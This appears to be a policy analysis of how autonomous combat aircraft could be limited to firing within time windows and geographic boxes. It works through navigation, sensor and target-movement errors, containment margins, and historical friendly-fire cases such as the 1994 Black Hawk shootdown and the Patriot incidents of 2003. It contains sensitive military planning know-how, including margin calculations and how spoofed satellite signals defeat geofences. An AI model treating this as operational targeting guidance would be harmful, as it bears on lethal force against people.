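*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits how often expiry may fail in anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that permanently deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

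If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could still be live after a month and up to 10 after four months. If none of the 1,000 self-destructed after the first month, the backup would have to disable 99% of them.

The protocol took effect on 3 December 1998 and had 106 parties in mid-2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. States could postpone applying the failure limits to older mines for up to nine years. The protocol sets no numerical failure limits for scattered mines aimed at vehicles, and requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

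Armies may still use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms if soldiers mark, fence and monitor the minefield and clear it before they abandon it. But an army is excused from these duties while enemy action has forced it off the ground, which is when civilians most need the fence. A message revoking an aircraft's authority to fire has the same weakness, since the fighting that makes a commander want to stop an attack can also cut the link. A mine that needs a battery stops working when the battery runs down, no matter who holds the minefield.

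A CCA could copy the combination of two mechanisms. Its clock would close the window, and the missile's release circuit would separately need a code that expired unless somebody renewed it. However, the failure rates that states accepted for mines would be too high for aircraft. If 500 CCAs each flew once a day and the window failed to close on one flight in 1,000, a failure would occur every two days on average.

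### Loitering munitions and endurance

Some weapons expire because they run out of fuel. Harpy, an Israeli cross between a drone and a missile, flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its maker, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous", and IAI advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is.

Scharre and Horowitz divide Harpy's maximum range of 500 kilometres by its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour to get a flight time of at least 2.7 hours. By the same method, the HARM, a much faster missile that also attacks radars, flies for about four and a half minutes. HARM crews have to aim at a particular radar because the missile has no time to search, whereas Harpy crews choose an area and leave the weapon to find a radar in it. Harpy crews delegate more authority because their weapon flies longer, and it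 need not have a better sensor than the HARM.

Other estimates of Harpy's endurance are much longer. Jensen cites up to nine hours for the Harpy NG, a newer version, and Palladyne AI, a vendor, gives the same number. In the notional example, a nine-hour weapon launched at 14:00 could attack until 23:00, seven hours after the commander's window closed.

The passage that Jensen quotes suggests that loitering munitions, with their built-in limits on range, could be a model for controlling autonomous weapons without human monitoring. The limit is dependable because jamming cannot keep a munition flying once its fuel runs out. But engineers set the limit when they design the weapon, long before a commander plans a particular attack, and every improvement in endurance means that the authority to fire lasts longer after launch.

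The Pentagon turned down one such weapon partly for this reason. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, recounts the decision in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works. Tests succeeded, but defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search area or the mission grew. A data link could have let the weapon seek human input but, according to Work, would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

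IAI's Harop flies for six hours, and its satellite link lets an operator select targets throughout, according to FlightGlobal. IAI told Janes that operators of the smaller Mini Harpy can stop an attack at any stage. A link lets a commander withdraw the authority to fire before it expires, but designers still have to decide what the munition may do if the link fails while it has hours of fuel left.

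Fuel is a weaker limit for a reusable aircraft like a CCA. It ends only the current flight, and the ground crew can refuel the aircraft without anyone considering whether its authority to fire should continue.

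## How wrong can a boundary be, and what margin covers the error?

The notional CCA may fire at enemy bombers inside a box 30 nautical miles wide and 60 long. To stay within it, the software needs the positions of the box's edges, the aircraft and the bomber, and the point where the missile will meet the bomber. Any of these can be wrong, by a few metres or by more than the width of the box. Designers can allow for some of the error with a containment margin, a strip inside the boundary in which the aircraft must hold fire. Against a fast target, though, the strip must take up most of the box.

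The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) sorts errors in map data into blunders, systematic errors and random errors. A blunder is a mistake such as a mistyped digit. A systematic error shifts every position the same way, while random errors scatter positions in all directions. The usual accuracy statistics assume that blunders and systematic errors have already been removed, so a margin based on those statistics covers only random errors.

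### A box in the wrong place

One degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles. If a planner types 35 degrees instead of 34 for every corner of a box that measures 60 nautical miles from north to south, the box moves north by its full length and no longer overlaps the intended area. If the planner makes that mistake at only one northern corner, the error adds a triangle that increases the box's area by half.

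Coordinates can also be correct but refer to the wrong datum, which is the model of the earth's shape and the starting point from which a map measures positions. *Datums* (2007), by GICHD, a Geneva centre that supports mine clearance, puts the resulting error at up to 200 or 300 metres. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, military maps of the Balkans from the mid-1990s used a 1950 European datum, with notes in the legend on converting positions to the modern one. A scan of such a map keeps the legend as part of the picture, but the file is not usually set up for a computer to read accurate coordinates from it.

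An error of 300 metres hardly matters in a box 30 miles wide, but some mapping errors are much larger. Many commercial and mobile map applications use Web Mercator, which treats the earth as a perfect sphere. The US military mapping agency found that Web Mercator and other non-standard reference systems may cause errors of up to 40,000 metres, according to GPS World's *NGA issues advisory notice on Web Mercator for mission critical operations*. That is about 22 nautical miles, or nearly three-quarters of the box's width.

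Height has a similar problem. A pressure altimeter assumes a standard atmosphere, and by a common pilots' rule of thumb, its reading is off by about 4% for every 10°C that the air is warmer or colder than standard. On a day 10°C colder than standard, an airliner whose altimeter reads 41,000 feet is really at about 39,400 feet. If a planner set the ceiling of the box at 40,000 feet by altimeter and the CCA measured height by satellite, the airliner would appear to be inside the box.

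A margin of 10 or 12 miles would not cover a 60-mile error in a box's position. Writing the corners more precisely doesn't help either, because precise corners can still be in the wrong place. The US Air Force wants coordinate formats that can express a tenth of a foot, but it distinguishes precision from accuracy.

The remedy for blunders and systematic errors is to compare the boundary with something independent. The aircraft could send back the box it has loaded, and an officer who did not draw it could check it on a chart against the commander's written order. Software could reject a box that lies outside the theatre or is larger than the order allows, but it would probably accept one that is the right size and 60 miles too far north.

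### Two versions of the same box

Two units can disagree about a box's boundary even when each has a correctly drawn box. In multinational operations, some partners may not see all the classified material in the orders, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that staffs may have to manage the airspace control order "in several versions on different networks". NATO considers complete interoperability between allies' command systems unlikely and wants staffs to define responsibilities unambiguously wherever airspace structures overlap.

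Suppose staff move the eastern edge of the box 15 miles west to make room for allied tankers. The tanker crews receive the change, but the CCA has lost its link and keeps the old edge. The CCA therefore still treats the closed half of the box as open. No margin based on navigation error would reliably cover this gap, because its size depends on how far staff choose to move the edge.

Renewable authority would end the disagreement between versions of the box sooner if each renewal included the version it applied to. An aircraft with an older version would then hold fire until it received the new one.

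### The aircraft's own position

Satellite navigation usually makes the aircraft's position error negligible on this scale, but an enemy can jam the signals or imitate them. The aircraft then depends on inertial navigation, which starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and rotations it measures, so small measurement errors also accumulate.

Pilotfriend's *Navigation Aids* puts the growth in an inertial system's position error at about 1 to 2 nautical miles per hour. US airline rules limit that error to 2 nautical miles per hour on 95% of flights lasting up to 10 hours (FAA, 2014). A later draft policy, the FAA's *Installation Guidance for Approved Inertial Navigation Systems*, lists the appendix that sets this limit as current. If a CCA lost satellite navigation at 14:00, its position estimate would be off by 2 nautical miles at 16:00 if the error grew at 1 nautical mile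 per hour, or by 4 at the airline limit. Military systems can be more accurate than airline ones, but there is no public figure for the CCA's.

*Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses flight recordings from a survey aircraft near Ottawa that carried a navigation-grade inertial system. At the start of the test periods, the system's position error ranged from 92 to 2,203 metres (about 1.2 nautical miles).

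An error in the CCA's own position also misplaces the target, because its radar measures where the bomber is relative to the CCA. If the navigation system places the CCA 2 miles west of its true position, the CCA will place the bomber 2 miles too far west, and a bomber a mile beyond the eastern edge of the box will appear to be a mile inside. The missile can still hit, because it needs only the relative position. A run of successful shots would therefore not reveal that the CCA was applying the box in the wrong place.

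False satellite signals are more dangerous than missing ones, because software that accepts a false fix will not widen its margin to cover the error. The software can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and treat a sudden jump as suspect, but an enemy who shifted the false position slowly could hide the change within normal inertial drift. Position errors also affect civil geofences. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a reconnaissance mission in which an uncrewed aircraft crossed its geofence several times, and suggests flawed position estimates as a possible cause.

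### The target's position

The US Air Force calls the difference between a target's actual and expected positions the target location error. Governments generally keep the accuracy of their fighter radars secret, so the example here is notional. A radar usually measures range more accurately than direction, and the same error in direction produces a larger position error at longer range. If the bearing is wrong by one degree, a bomber 40 miles away will appear 0.7 miles to one side of its true position.

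Old data adds to the error. If an F-22 detects the bomber and the track takes six seconds to reach the CCA, a 600-knot bomber has moved a nautical mile. The software can project the track forward, but that depends on the bomber flying straight.

For attacks on ground targets, the 2004 US study *Integrated Fire Support* called for sensors whose target location error is comparable to the weapon's error. An air-to-air missile with its own seeker can work with a less accurate track, because it corrects its course as it closes in. But the boundary check happens before launch, when the software has only the track.

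### Movement after launch

The bomber flies 10 nautical miles during the missile's 60-second flight, far more than the likely navigation or sensor error. Better measurement would not remove this uncertainty, because the bomber's crew decides which way to fly after the missile has launched.

Civil designers also size their buffers by multiplying speed by time. In *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019), a drone with a top speed of 250 knots and 20 seconds for a decision gets a buffer of 2,572 metres. A drone near its limit can correct itself, but a missile already in flight may not be able to. In *DesCert* (2022), software that detects a breach tries to bring the drone back behind its margin within five seconds, and lands it if that fails.

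The missile can also cross the boundary. If it missed at a notional 2,400 knots and nothing destroyed it, it would travel another 10 miles in 15 seconds, mostly in the same direction. This matters most when the CCA fires towards the nearest edge.

### Calculating the containment margin

The simplest margin adds the position error to the distance that the target could cover while the missile is in flight:

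margin = position error + (target speed × missile flight time)

With perfect navigation the margin is 10 miles. The aircraft has to apply it on all four sides, which shrinks the 30-by-60-mile box to 10 by 40 miles, or 22% of its area. Two hours of inertial drift at 1 mile an hour raise the margin to 12 miles and leave 6 by 36 miles, or 12%.

The table extends the notional example, with distances in nautical miles.

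| Case | Position error | Target movement | Margin | Area left | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation works | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 by 40 | 22% |
| One hour of drift at 1 mile an hour | 1 | 10 | 11 | 8 by 38 | 17% |
| Two hours of drift at 1 mile an hour | 2 | 10 | 12 | 6 by 36 | 12% |
| The same, with a 1-mile sensor error | 3 | 10 | 13 | 4 by 34 | 8% |
| Two hours of drift at the airline limit | 4 | 10 | 14 | 2 by 32 | 4% |
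| Satellite navigation works, but the missile flies for 90 seconds | 0 | 15 | 15 | None | 0% |

The last row uses the missile's notional 90-second battery life. If a designer set the margin by it, the aircraft could never fire.

A bomber flying due east would cross the whole box in three minutes and the 6-mile strip in 36 seconds. The CCA would have to launch during those 36 seconds.

These shares count only area, but the box also has a floor and a ceiling. If the floor were at 20,000 feet and the ceiling at 40,000, and the bomber could climb or dive 5,000 feet in a minute, the same reasoning would take 5,000 feet off the top and bottom, halving the usable height. The 22% of the area would then be 11% of the volume.

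### What a probabilistic margin would change

The sum is a worst case. It assumes that the navigation and sensor errors are both at their maximum and both point towards the nearest edge, and that the bomber turns towards that edge at the moment of launch and flies straight to it.

Independent errors rarely add up in full, so engineers usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A 2-mile navigation error and a 1-mile sensor error then give about 2.2 miles instead of 3. In the table's fourth case, this would cut the margin only from 13 miles to 12.2, because most of the margin comes from movement.

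A probabilistic margin also needs a stated probability. The US Air Force quotes map accuracy at 90%, but the accuracy of some weapons at 50%, meaning that half of them fall inside the stated radius. If errors follow a bell-shaped pattern equally in every direction, a radius of 1 mile at 50% is equivalent to 1.8 miles at 90% or 3.2 miles at 99.9%. A designer who mistook a 50% radius for a 99.9% radius could make a margin less than a third of the intended size.

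For civil navigation, the FAA's *Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* requires an aircraft to meet the stated accuracy for 95% of its flight time, and one class of system must also monitor its own performance and give an alert. For weapons, 95% may be too lenient. If the airline limit of 4 miles after two hours is a 95% figure, the 99.9% figure is about 6 miles, assuming the same bell-shaped distribution of errors. The total margin would then be 16 miles, which would leave nothing of the box.

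Drift also affects a whole flight. If one CCA in 20 has a larger error than its margin allows, every missile it fires during that flight has the same error.

The bomber's movement should not be treated as random in the same way, because a crew that knew where the boundary was could turn towards it deliberately, even if records might show that most bombers hold their course until late in an attack. A better way to shrink this part of the margin is to use the physical limits on how the aircraft can move. For example, a bomber heading east that cannot turn harder than 3 g, or three times the force of gravity, takes 35 seconds to reverse course. That leaves 25 seconds to fly back west, so it ends up about 4 miles west of where it was at launch. It can get about 9 miles north or south, and 10 miles east. Margins of those sizes leave 16 by 42 miles, or 37% of the box. With 2 miles of drift added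 on every side, 25% remains, about twice the share under the simple rule.

The saving is smaller for a fighter. One that could turn at 9 g without losing speed could get about 8 miles back in the same minute, leaving 27% of the box before allowing for any drift. The software would also need the type of aircraft it was tracking, which is the input a small independent monitor is least able to check.

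### Where margins work

Margins work best for slow targets and large zones. Against a truck driving at 15 knots, an aircraft with perfect navigation could use more than 97% of the same box, but two hours of navigation drift would reduce this to 79%. For ground targets, navigation error therefore accounts for most of the margin, and better navigation would recover most of the lost area.

In air combat, a margin removes a larger share of a small zone than of a large one. Of the two notional authorities that differ so much under the Red Cross's proposed limits, the square 500 miles on each side keeps 91% of its area with a 12-mile margin. The square 20 miles on each side keeps none, and would keep none even with perfect navigation. The aircraft could therefore never take a 60-second shot at a fast target under the smaller authority, which is the one more likely to satisfy the Red Cross.

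Small zones can still be useful, but because of this conflict a commander who wants one has to limit it to short shots or slow targets, or accept that some missiles will land outside the line.

### Ways to recover the lost area

Better navigation is the least controversial option, but its benefit is limited. Eliminating all the drift in the main example raises the usable share only from 12% to 22%, and the bomber's movement takes up the rest.

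One candidate is magnetic navigation, which compares the earth's local magnetic field with a map. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Improved Magnetic Navigation* (2026) cites a flight with a typical error of about 13 metres over an hour, flown 300 metres above the ground with a high-resolution map and carefully calibrated sensors. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025) claims better accuracy than a high-grade inertial system in field trials. But the magnetic pattern fades with height, and a CCA would probably fly much higher than 300 metres, over territory that may not have good maps. A straight route through an area where the field varies little can also provide too little information to correct the drift, so the aircraft might have to choose a route that suits navigation instead of combat.

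Such a system would also have to detect its own errors so that the software could widen the margin. *AMISS* (2026) proposes a way to detect faults in magnetic navigation, but its tests simulate an aircraft at 1,000 metres and about 175 knots.

Shorter shots leave much more of the box. If the CCA fires only when the missile will arrive within 30 seconds, the bomber can cover 5 miles instead of 10. Even with 2 miles of drift, an area of 16 by 46 miles remains, or 41% of the box. But the CCA has to get much closer before it fires, which gives enemy fighters more time to shoot first. The Air Force might accept that risk for an aircraft without a crew, but a CCA shot down on the way in cannot protect the F-22 it accompanies.

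The commander can restore the firing area by drawing a larger zone. To keep the full 30 by 60 miles with a 12-mile margin, the commander would need a box of 54 by 84 miles, which is two and a half times the area. More airliners and friendly aircraft could enter it, and the commander would know less about what was inside.

The commander could instead keep the original box and add a buffer outside it. The CCA could then fire at any bomber that appeared to be inside the box at launch, and other aircraft would have to stay out of a 12-mile strip around the box. Civil geofences already use similar layers. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes a system with a warning area and a termination area next to the no-fly zone.

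The buffer closes as much airspace as the larger box would, but the aircraft may not choose a target it locates in the strip. A missile may still arrive there, and the commander would have to authorise that explicitly to comply with Directive 3000.09. If the box borders a neutral country, it may be that nobody can close the strip on that side.

The four edges do not need the same margin. Where the box borders empty sea, a missile that lands a few miles outside may harm nobody, so a thin margin would be enough. Where it borders an airline route, the commander could insist on the full 12 miles. If only the eastern edge needed that margin and the other three had clear buffers outside the box, the CCA could use 18 by 60 miles, or 60% of the box. Planners would then have to record a margin for each edge and update it whenever the traffic beyond that edge changed.

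## What happened when crews and automatic weapons relied on zones?

A containment margin protects people outside the box, but in the best-documented friendly-fire cases the victims were mostly where they were supposed to be, and the shooters mistook them for something hostile. Four questions apply to each case: whether the boundary was in the right place, whether everyone had the same information about it, whether the shooter treated location as proof of identity, and whether an automatic boundary check would have blocked the shot.

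### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

To protect the Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. On 14 April 1994, two US F-15s enforcing this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the sequence of events.

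The F-15s were supposed to search the zone by radar before any other aircraft entered it, but the Black Hawks were already inside, flying east from the town of Zakhu. The F-15 pilots didn't know this, although an AWACS crew over Turkey did. The day's air tasking order gave the helicopters' flight times only as "as required". The pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, and nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. When electronic interrogation produced no consistent reply, each pilot flew past to look at the helicopters, the lead pilot for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a type of attack helicopter that Iraq flew, and each F-15 fired one missile.

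The boundary was correct, and the helicopters were well inside it. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and the helicopters were not behaving in a hostile way. He assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, although he acknowledged that Syria and Iran also flew Hinds. He had looked at the helicopters' shape but relied on the zone to determine their nationality.

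Friendly aircraft were also supposed to switch to a different identification code when they entered the zone, but the Black Hawk crews routinely kept the outside code, and nobody had told them this was wrong. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed that code for the missing reply. GAO disagreed, because with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have displayed a reply regardless of the code. Neither investigation could explain why the encrypted identification mode, which is harder to fake, also failed.

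A boundary check would have allowed this shot because the target was inside the zone. The lead pilot also reported a type that any list of hostile helicopters would include. A rule that let any friendly reply block a shot might have stopped it. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that he had received a friendly encrypted reply at first. Nine days later, he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to a system anomaly. The AWACS had also been receiving friendly replies from the helicopters intermittently for about seven minutes before the shootdown.

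The F-15 pilots had time to ask before they fired. The mission director told GAO that the helicopters were so slow that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refueled and come back before the helicopters could have crossed the 36th parallel. The airspace control order required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who had authority to stop the attack. Officials said they had designed the order to slow such encounters. The pilots did not report the interception, and the officials attributed this to poor discipline. The task force's commander also blamed rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later.

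Commanders began making corrections within a day. They put helicopter flight times on the air tasking order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. Before entering the zone, every aircraft needed spoken confirmation that its encrypted reply was working. None of the immediate corrections that GAO lists moved the zone's boundary.

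Software could use the published flight times to create a temporary restriction around the helicopters, but the staff had written "as required" because the helicopters' schedule was uncertain. A restriction would therefore have had to cover a large area for most of the day or move with the helicopters.

### The Iraqi fighter that was outside the zone

About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots prepared to attack an Iraqi fighter that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The officer aboard the AWACS determined that it was outside, suspected that the Iraqis were setting a trap, and told the pilots to stop. They did not respond to several calls, so he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base, and they complied.

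This is the clearest case for an automatic fence, because the dispute was about position and the pilots were slow to obey. A fence using the AWACS's track would have blocked the shot, but one using the same information as the pilots might have placed the fighter inside the zone and allowed it.

### A Tornado on the published route home, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was beginning its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

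The computer classified targets by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The crew on the ground saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board of inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

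Both the Tornado and the battery had identification problems. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew did not know about the failure, so they could not use the procedure for aircraft with failed transponders. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

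The Tornado crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The board found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote that procedure had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which way their missiles would fly.

Limiting the battery to firing within a zone around itself would not have saved the Tornado, which was flying towards the battery. A corridor in which the battery could not fire might have saved it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended safe return corridors. But a battery that had not received its identification codes might not have received the corridor data either. If its software held fire whenever such data was missing, the battery could not have defended itself against a real missile.

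### A navy jet and the odds against Patriot

On 2 April 2003 another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, whose F/A-18C was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give White's route, so it is unclear whether a corridor would have covered him. A check on position alone would probably have allowed the shot, because the error was in identifying the target.

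The Board found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A hypothetical system that mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets, against nine real ones. Even an error rate that low can be far too high when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

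The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. Training also contributed. An Army briefing acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track friendly and enemy aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

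Patriot had no assigned role in shooting down aircraft in 2003. This did not protect the Tornado because the battery could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, and its computer classified the Tornado as one. A CCA could go wrong in the same way if it were allowed to shoot at incoming missiles after its engagement window closes, because its software might mistake a friendly fighter flying towards it for a missile.

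The U.S. Army (2004) reported that in a third Patriot incident, a US F-16 fired on a battery, whose crew escaped injury. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board. A no-fire area around the battery, loaded into every aircraft, could have helped a great deal, because a battery stays in one place for hours or days and its own side ought to know where it is. Staff would have to move the area whenever the battery moved.

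### The canal at Nasiriyah, 2003

On 23 March 2003, the day after the Tornado was lost, US Marines were fighting for the bridges in Nasiriyah, a city in southern Iraq. Two US A-10 attack aircraft struck a company of Marines that had crossed a canal on the city's northern side. The air controller who cleared the attack was with a different company and believed no Marines were north of the canal.

US Central Command, which ran the war, published its findings in March 2004 and blamed poor coordination about where friendly forces were. Eighteen Marines died in the company's battle that day. Investigators attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire but could not tell whether the Iraqis or the A-10s had caused the other ten.

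The controller had used a form of clearance that lets aircraft attack targets meeting a description repeatedly, without fresh approval for each attack. This is close to delegated authority to fire, although the A-10s still had pilots. The canal was easy to see from the air, and no evidence suggests that anybody plotted it wrongly. The controller was wrong about who had crossed it, and from then on vehicles on the far side were treated as Iraqi.

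A boundary check would have confirmed that the vehicles were north of the canal and allowed the attack. An uncrewed aircraft with no link might have done more damage, because nobody could have told it to stop. A rule based on where the Marines were would have worked better. After the war, according to Government Executive, the Army was speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a system that reports the positions of friendly units. Software could draw a moving no-fire area around each reported vehicle, but it would not protect a vehicle whose transmitter had failed. If the aircraft had to hold fire whenever a unit stopped reporting, a damaged transmitter could cut off air support to the Marines who needed it most.

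### USS Gettysburg and the returning strike, 2024

Both Patriot shootdowns came in the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the US Navy had been fighting in the Red Sea for more than a year. F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman were returning from a strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the crew mistook one for an incoming missile, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The F/A-18F was descending towards the carrier when its pilot saw the cruiser's missile rise, according to Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The Navy lost that aircraft, and another missile narrowly missed a second F/A-18. Nobody was seriously injured.

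Business Insider's account, which Ubiratã Online reposted, says the crew thought both jets were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The Navy's investigation blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Janes reported that the Navy's own summary emphasised a lack of integrated training opportunities. These findings concern the crew and its equipment more than the position of any boundary.

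The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but by the time commanders saw the mistake coming, it was too late to use it. In terms of the earlier software check, the revocation could not arrive before launch. Renewable authority would not have helped either, because a 10-minute grant could have outlasted the whole episode.

A no-fire corridor to the carrier might have saved the F/A-18, but an enemy anti-ship missile aimed at the carrier could also enter the corridor, where it would be safe from the ship's defences during the last part of its flight. Commanders could limit the corridor to certain heights and speeds, open it only when aircraft were due, and let a person override it. Each of these measures would bring back some of the judgment that the crew got wrong.

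### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the US and Israeli war against Iran. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members had ejected safely (Blick, *Plusieurs F-15 américains abattus par erreur au Koweït*). In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also counted the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

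The cause of the shootdown is much less certain. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a preliminary inquiry suspected the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, who fired three missiles. Kuwait opened its own investigation. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) cites unnamed sources who told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar.

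If that account is right, the F-15Es were victims of the same mistake that contributed to the Black Hawk shootdown, which was to assume that an unexpected aircraft in a tense area was an enemy. But these reports do not establish which zones were in force, whether the Kuwaiti pilot had the American routes, or what identification he attempted, so the case is not evidence for or against boundary checks.

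### Which shots a fence would have stopped

The table leaves out the Kuwaiti case. "Unclear" means that the published findings used here do not settle the question.

| Case | Was the boundary right? | Did everyone have the same information? | Did location stand in for identity? | Would a boundary check have stopped the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi fighter, 1994 (no shot fired) | Yes | No, pilots and AWACS disagreed about its position | No, it was Iraqi | Yes, using the AWACS's track |
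| Black Hawks, 1994 | Yes | No, on codes and flight times | Partly | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | The return route ignored the Patriot batteries | No, the battery was poorly connected | No, flight profile did | Only with a no-fire corridor |
| Navy F/A-18C, 2003 | Unclear | Unclear | No, the system misclassified it | Probably not |
| F-16 attack on a Patriot battery, 2003 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with a no-fire area around the battery |
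| Marines at Nasiriyah, 2003 | The canal was in the right place | No, on who had crossed it | Yes | No |
| Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | No, the crew took it for a missile | Only with a no-fire corridor |

A fence around the area where firing was permitted would have helped most clearly with the Iraqi fighter and the F-16. In both cases, whether to fire depended on a location that someone on the friendly side knew or should have known. A fence would have made no difference for the Black Hawks and the F/A-18C, because the shooters misidentified aircraft that were inside the permitted area.

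Nasiriyah and the Gettysburg case show how a fence could make matters worse. At Nasiriyah, it would have seemed to confirm a false belief independently. A pilot who sees "inside zone: permitted" on a display may take it as evidence that the target is hostile, especially after training to trust the system. The message should therefore say only that the boundary does not prevent the shot. In the Gettysburg case, the danger comes from a no-fire corridor, because one wide enough for tired pilots returning at night also gives an enemy missile more room. The same risk partly applies to the Tornado, since a real anti-radiation missile could have flown down its corridor.

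Restrictions did better than permissions in these cases. Apart from the shot at the Iraqi fighter, every shot that a fence could plausibly have prevented would have required a restriction around a friendly aircraft or unit to stop it. That favours the rule that restrictions override permissions, but it also makes the system depend on somebody knowing where friendly forces are and telling the shooter in time, which did not happen in most of these cases.

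The cases give mixed evidence about human control. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, and the actions of the officer who stopped the F-15s in April 1994 support that recommendation. But people also chose to fire on the Black Hawks and the F/A-18F without using all the information available nearby. A person helps most when they have a separate source of information and enough time to consult it, as the officer on the AWACS did. An operator who sees only the software's classification and has a minute to accept or reject it adds much less.

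### The record of uneventful use

Before the shootdown, crews in the northern no-fly zone had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Choosing which missiles to engage by the area they threaten is a sensible use of a zone, provided that the system has correctly identified them as missiles.

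Kill boxes have accounted for a much larger share of air attacks. In the US-led air component's own tally of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 15,000 of roughly 20,000 aim points fell into a category that combined kill box interdiction with close air support (attacks near friendly troops). Zones that removed some of the usual coordination were evidently workable on a large scale.

But the tally is weak evidence of safety, because it counts aim points rather than correct decisions and does not separate attacks in kill boxes from attacks that a controller directed. Conditions in 1991 also made the boxes safer. The air component used its grid beyond the fire support coordination line, and for the first five weeks of the war most of the coalition's ground troops had not yet crossed into the area under attack. Almost any military vehicle there was Iraqi, so a pilot who relied too much on location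 would usually still have been right. Nasiriyah, by contrast, was a city where the front line moved within hours.

One shootdown in the 50,000 hours is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. If shootdowns occur at random and at a constant rate, the usual 95% interval runs from about one per 9,000 hours to one per two million. In a notional fleet of 500 CCAs, each flying two hours a day, those rates would mean a shootdown every nine days or every five and a half years. The hours also include refuelling, transit and quiet patrols, whereas the risk comes from meetings with unidentified aircraft, and nobody counted how many of those meetings ended correctly.

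Investigators study accidents and rarely study the flights on which a boundary worked. When a pilot turns back at the edge of a zone, or a controller withholds clearance because a box is closed, there is usually no public record. Inquiries therefore probably understate how often zones prevent mistakes. An attack on the wrong vehicles deep in enemy territory may also never prompt an inquiry.

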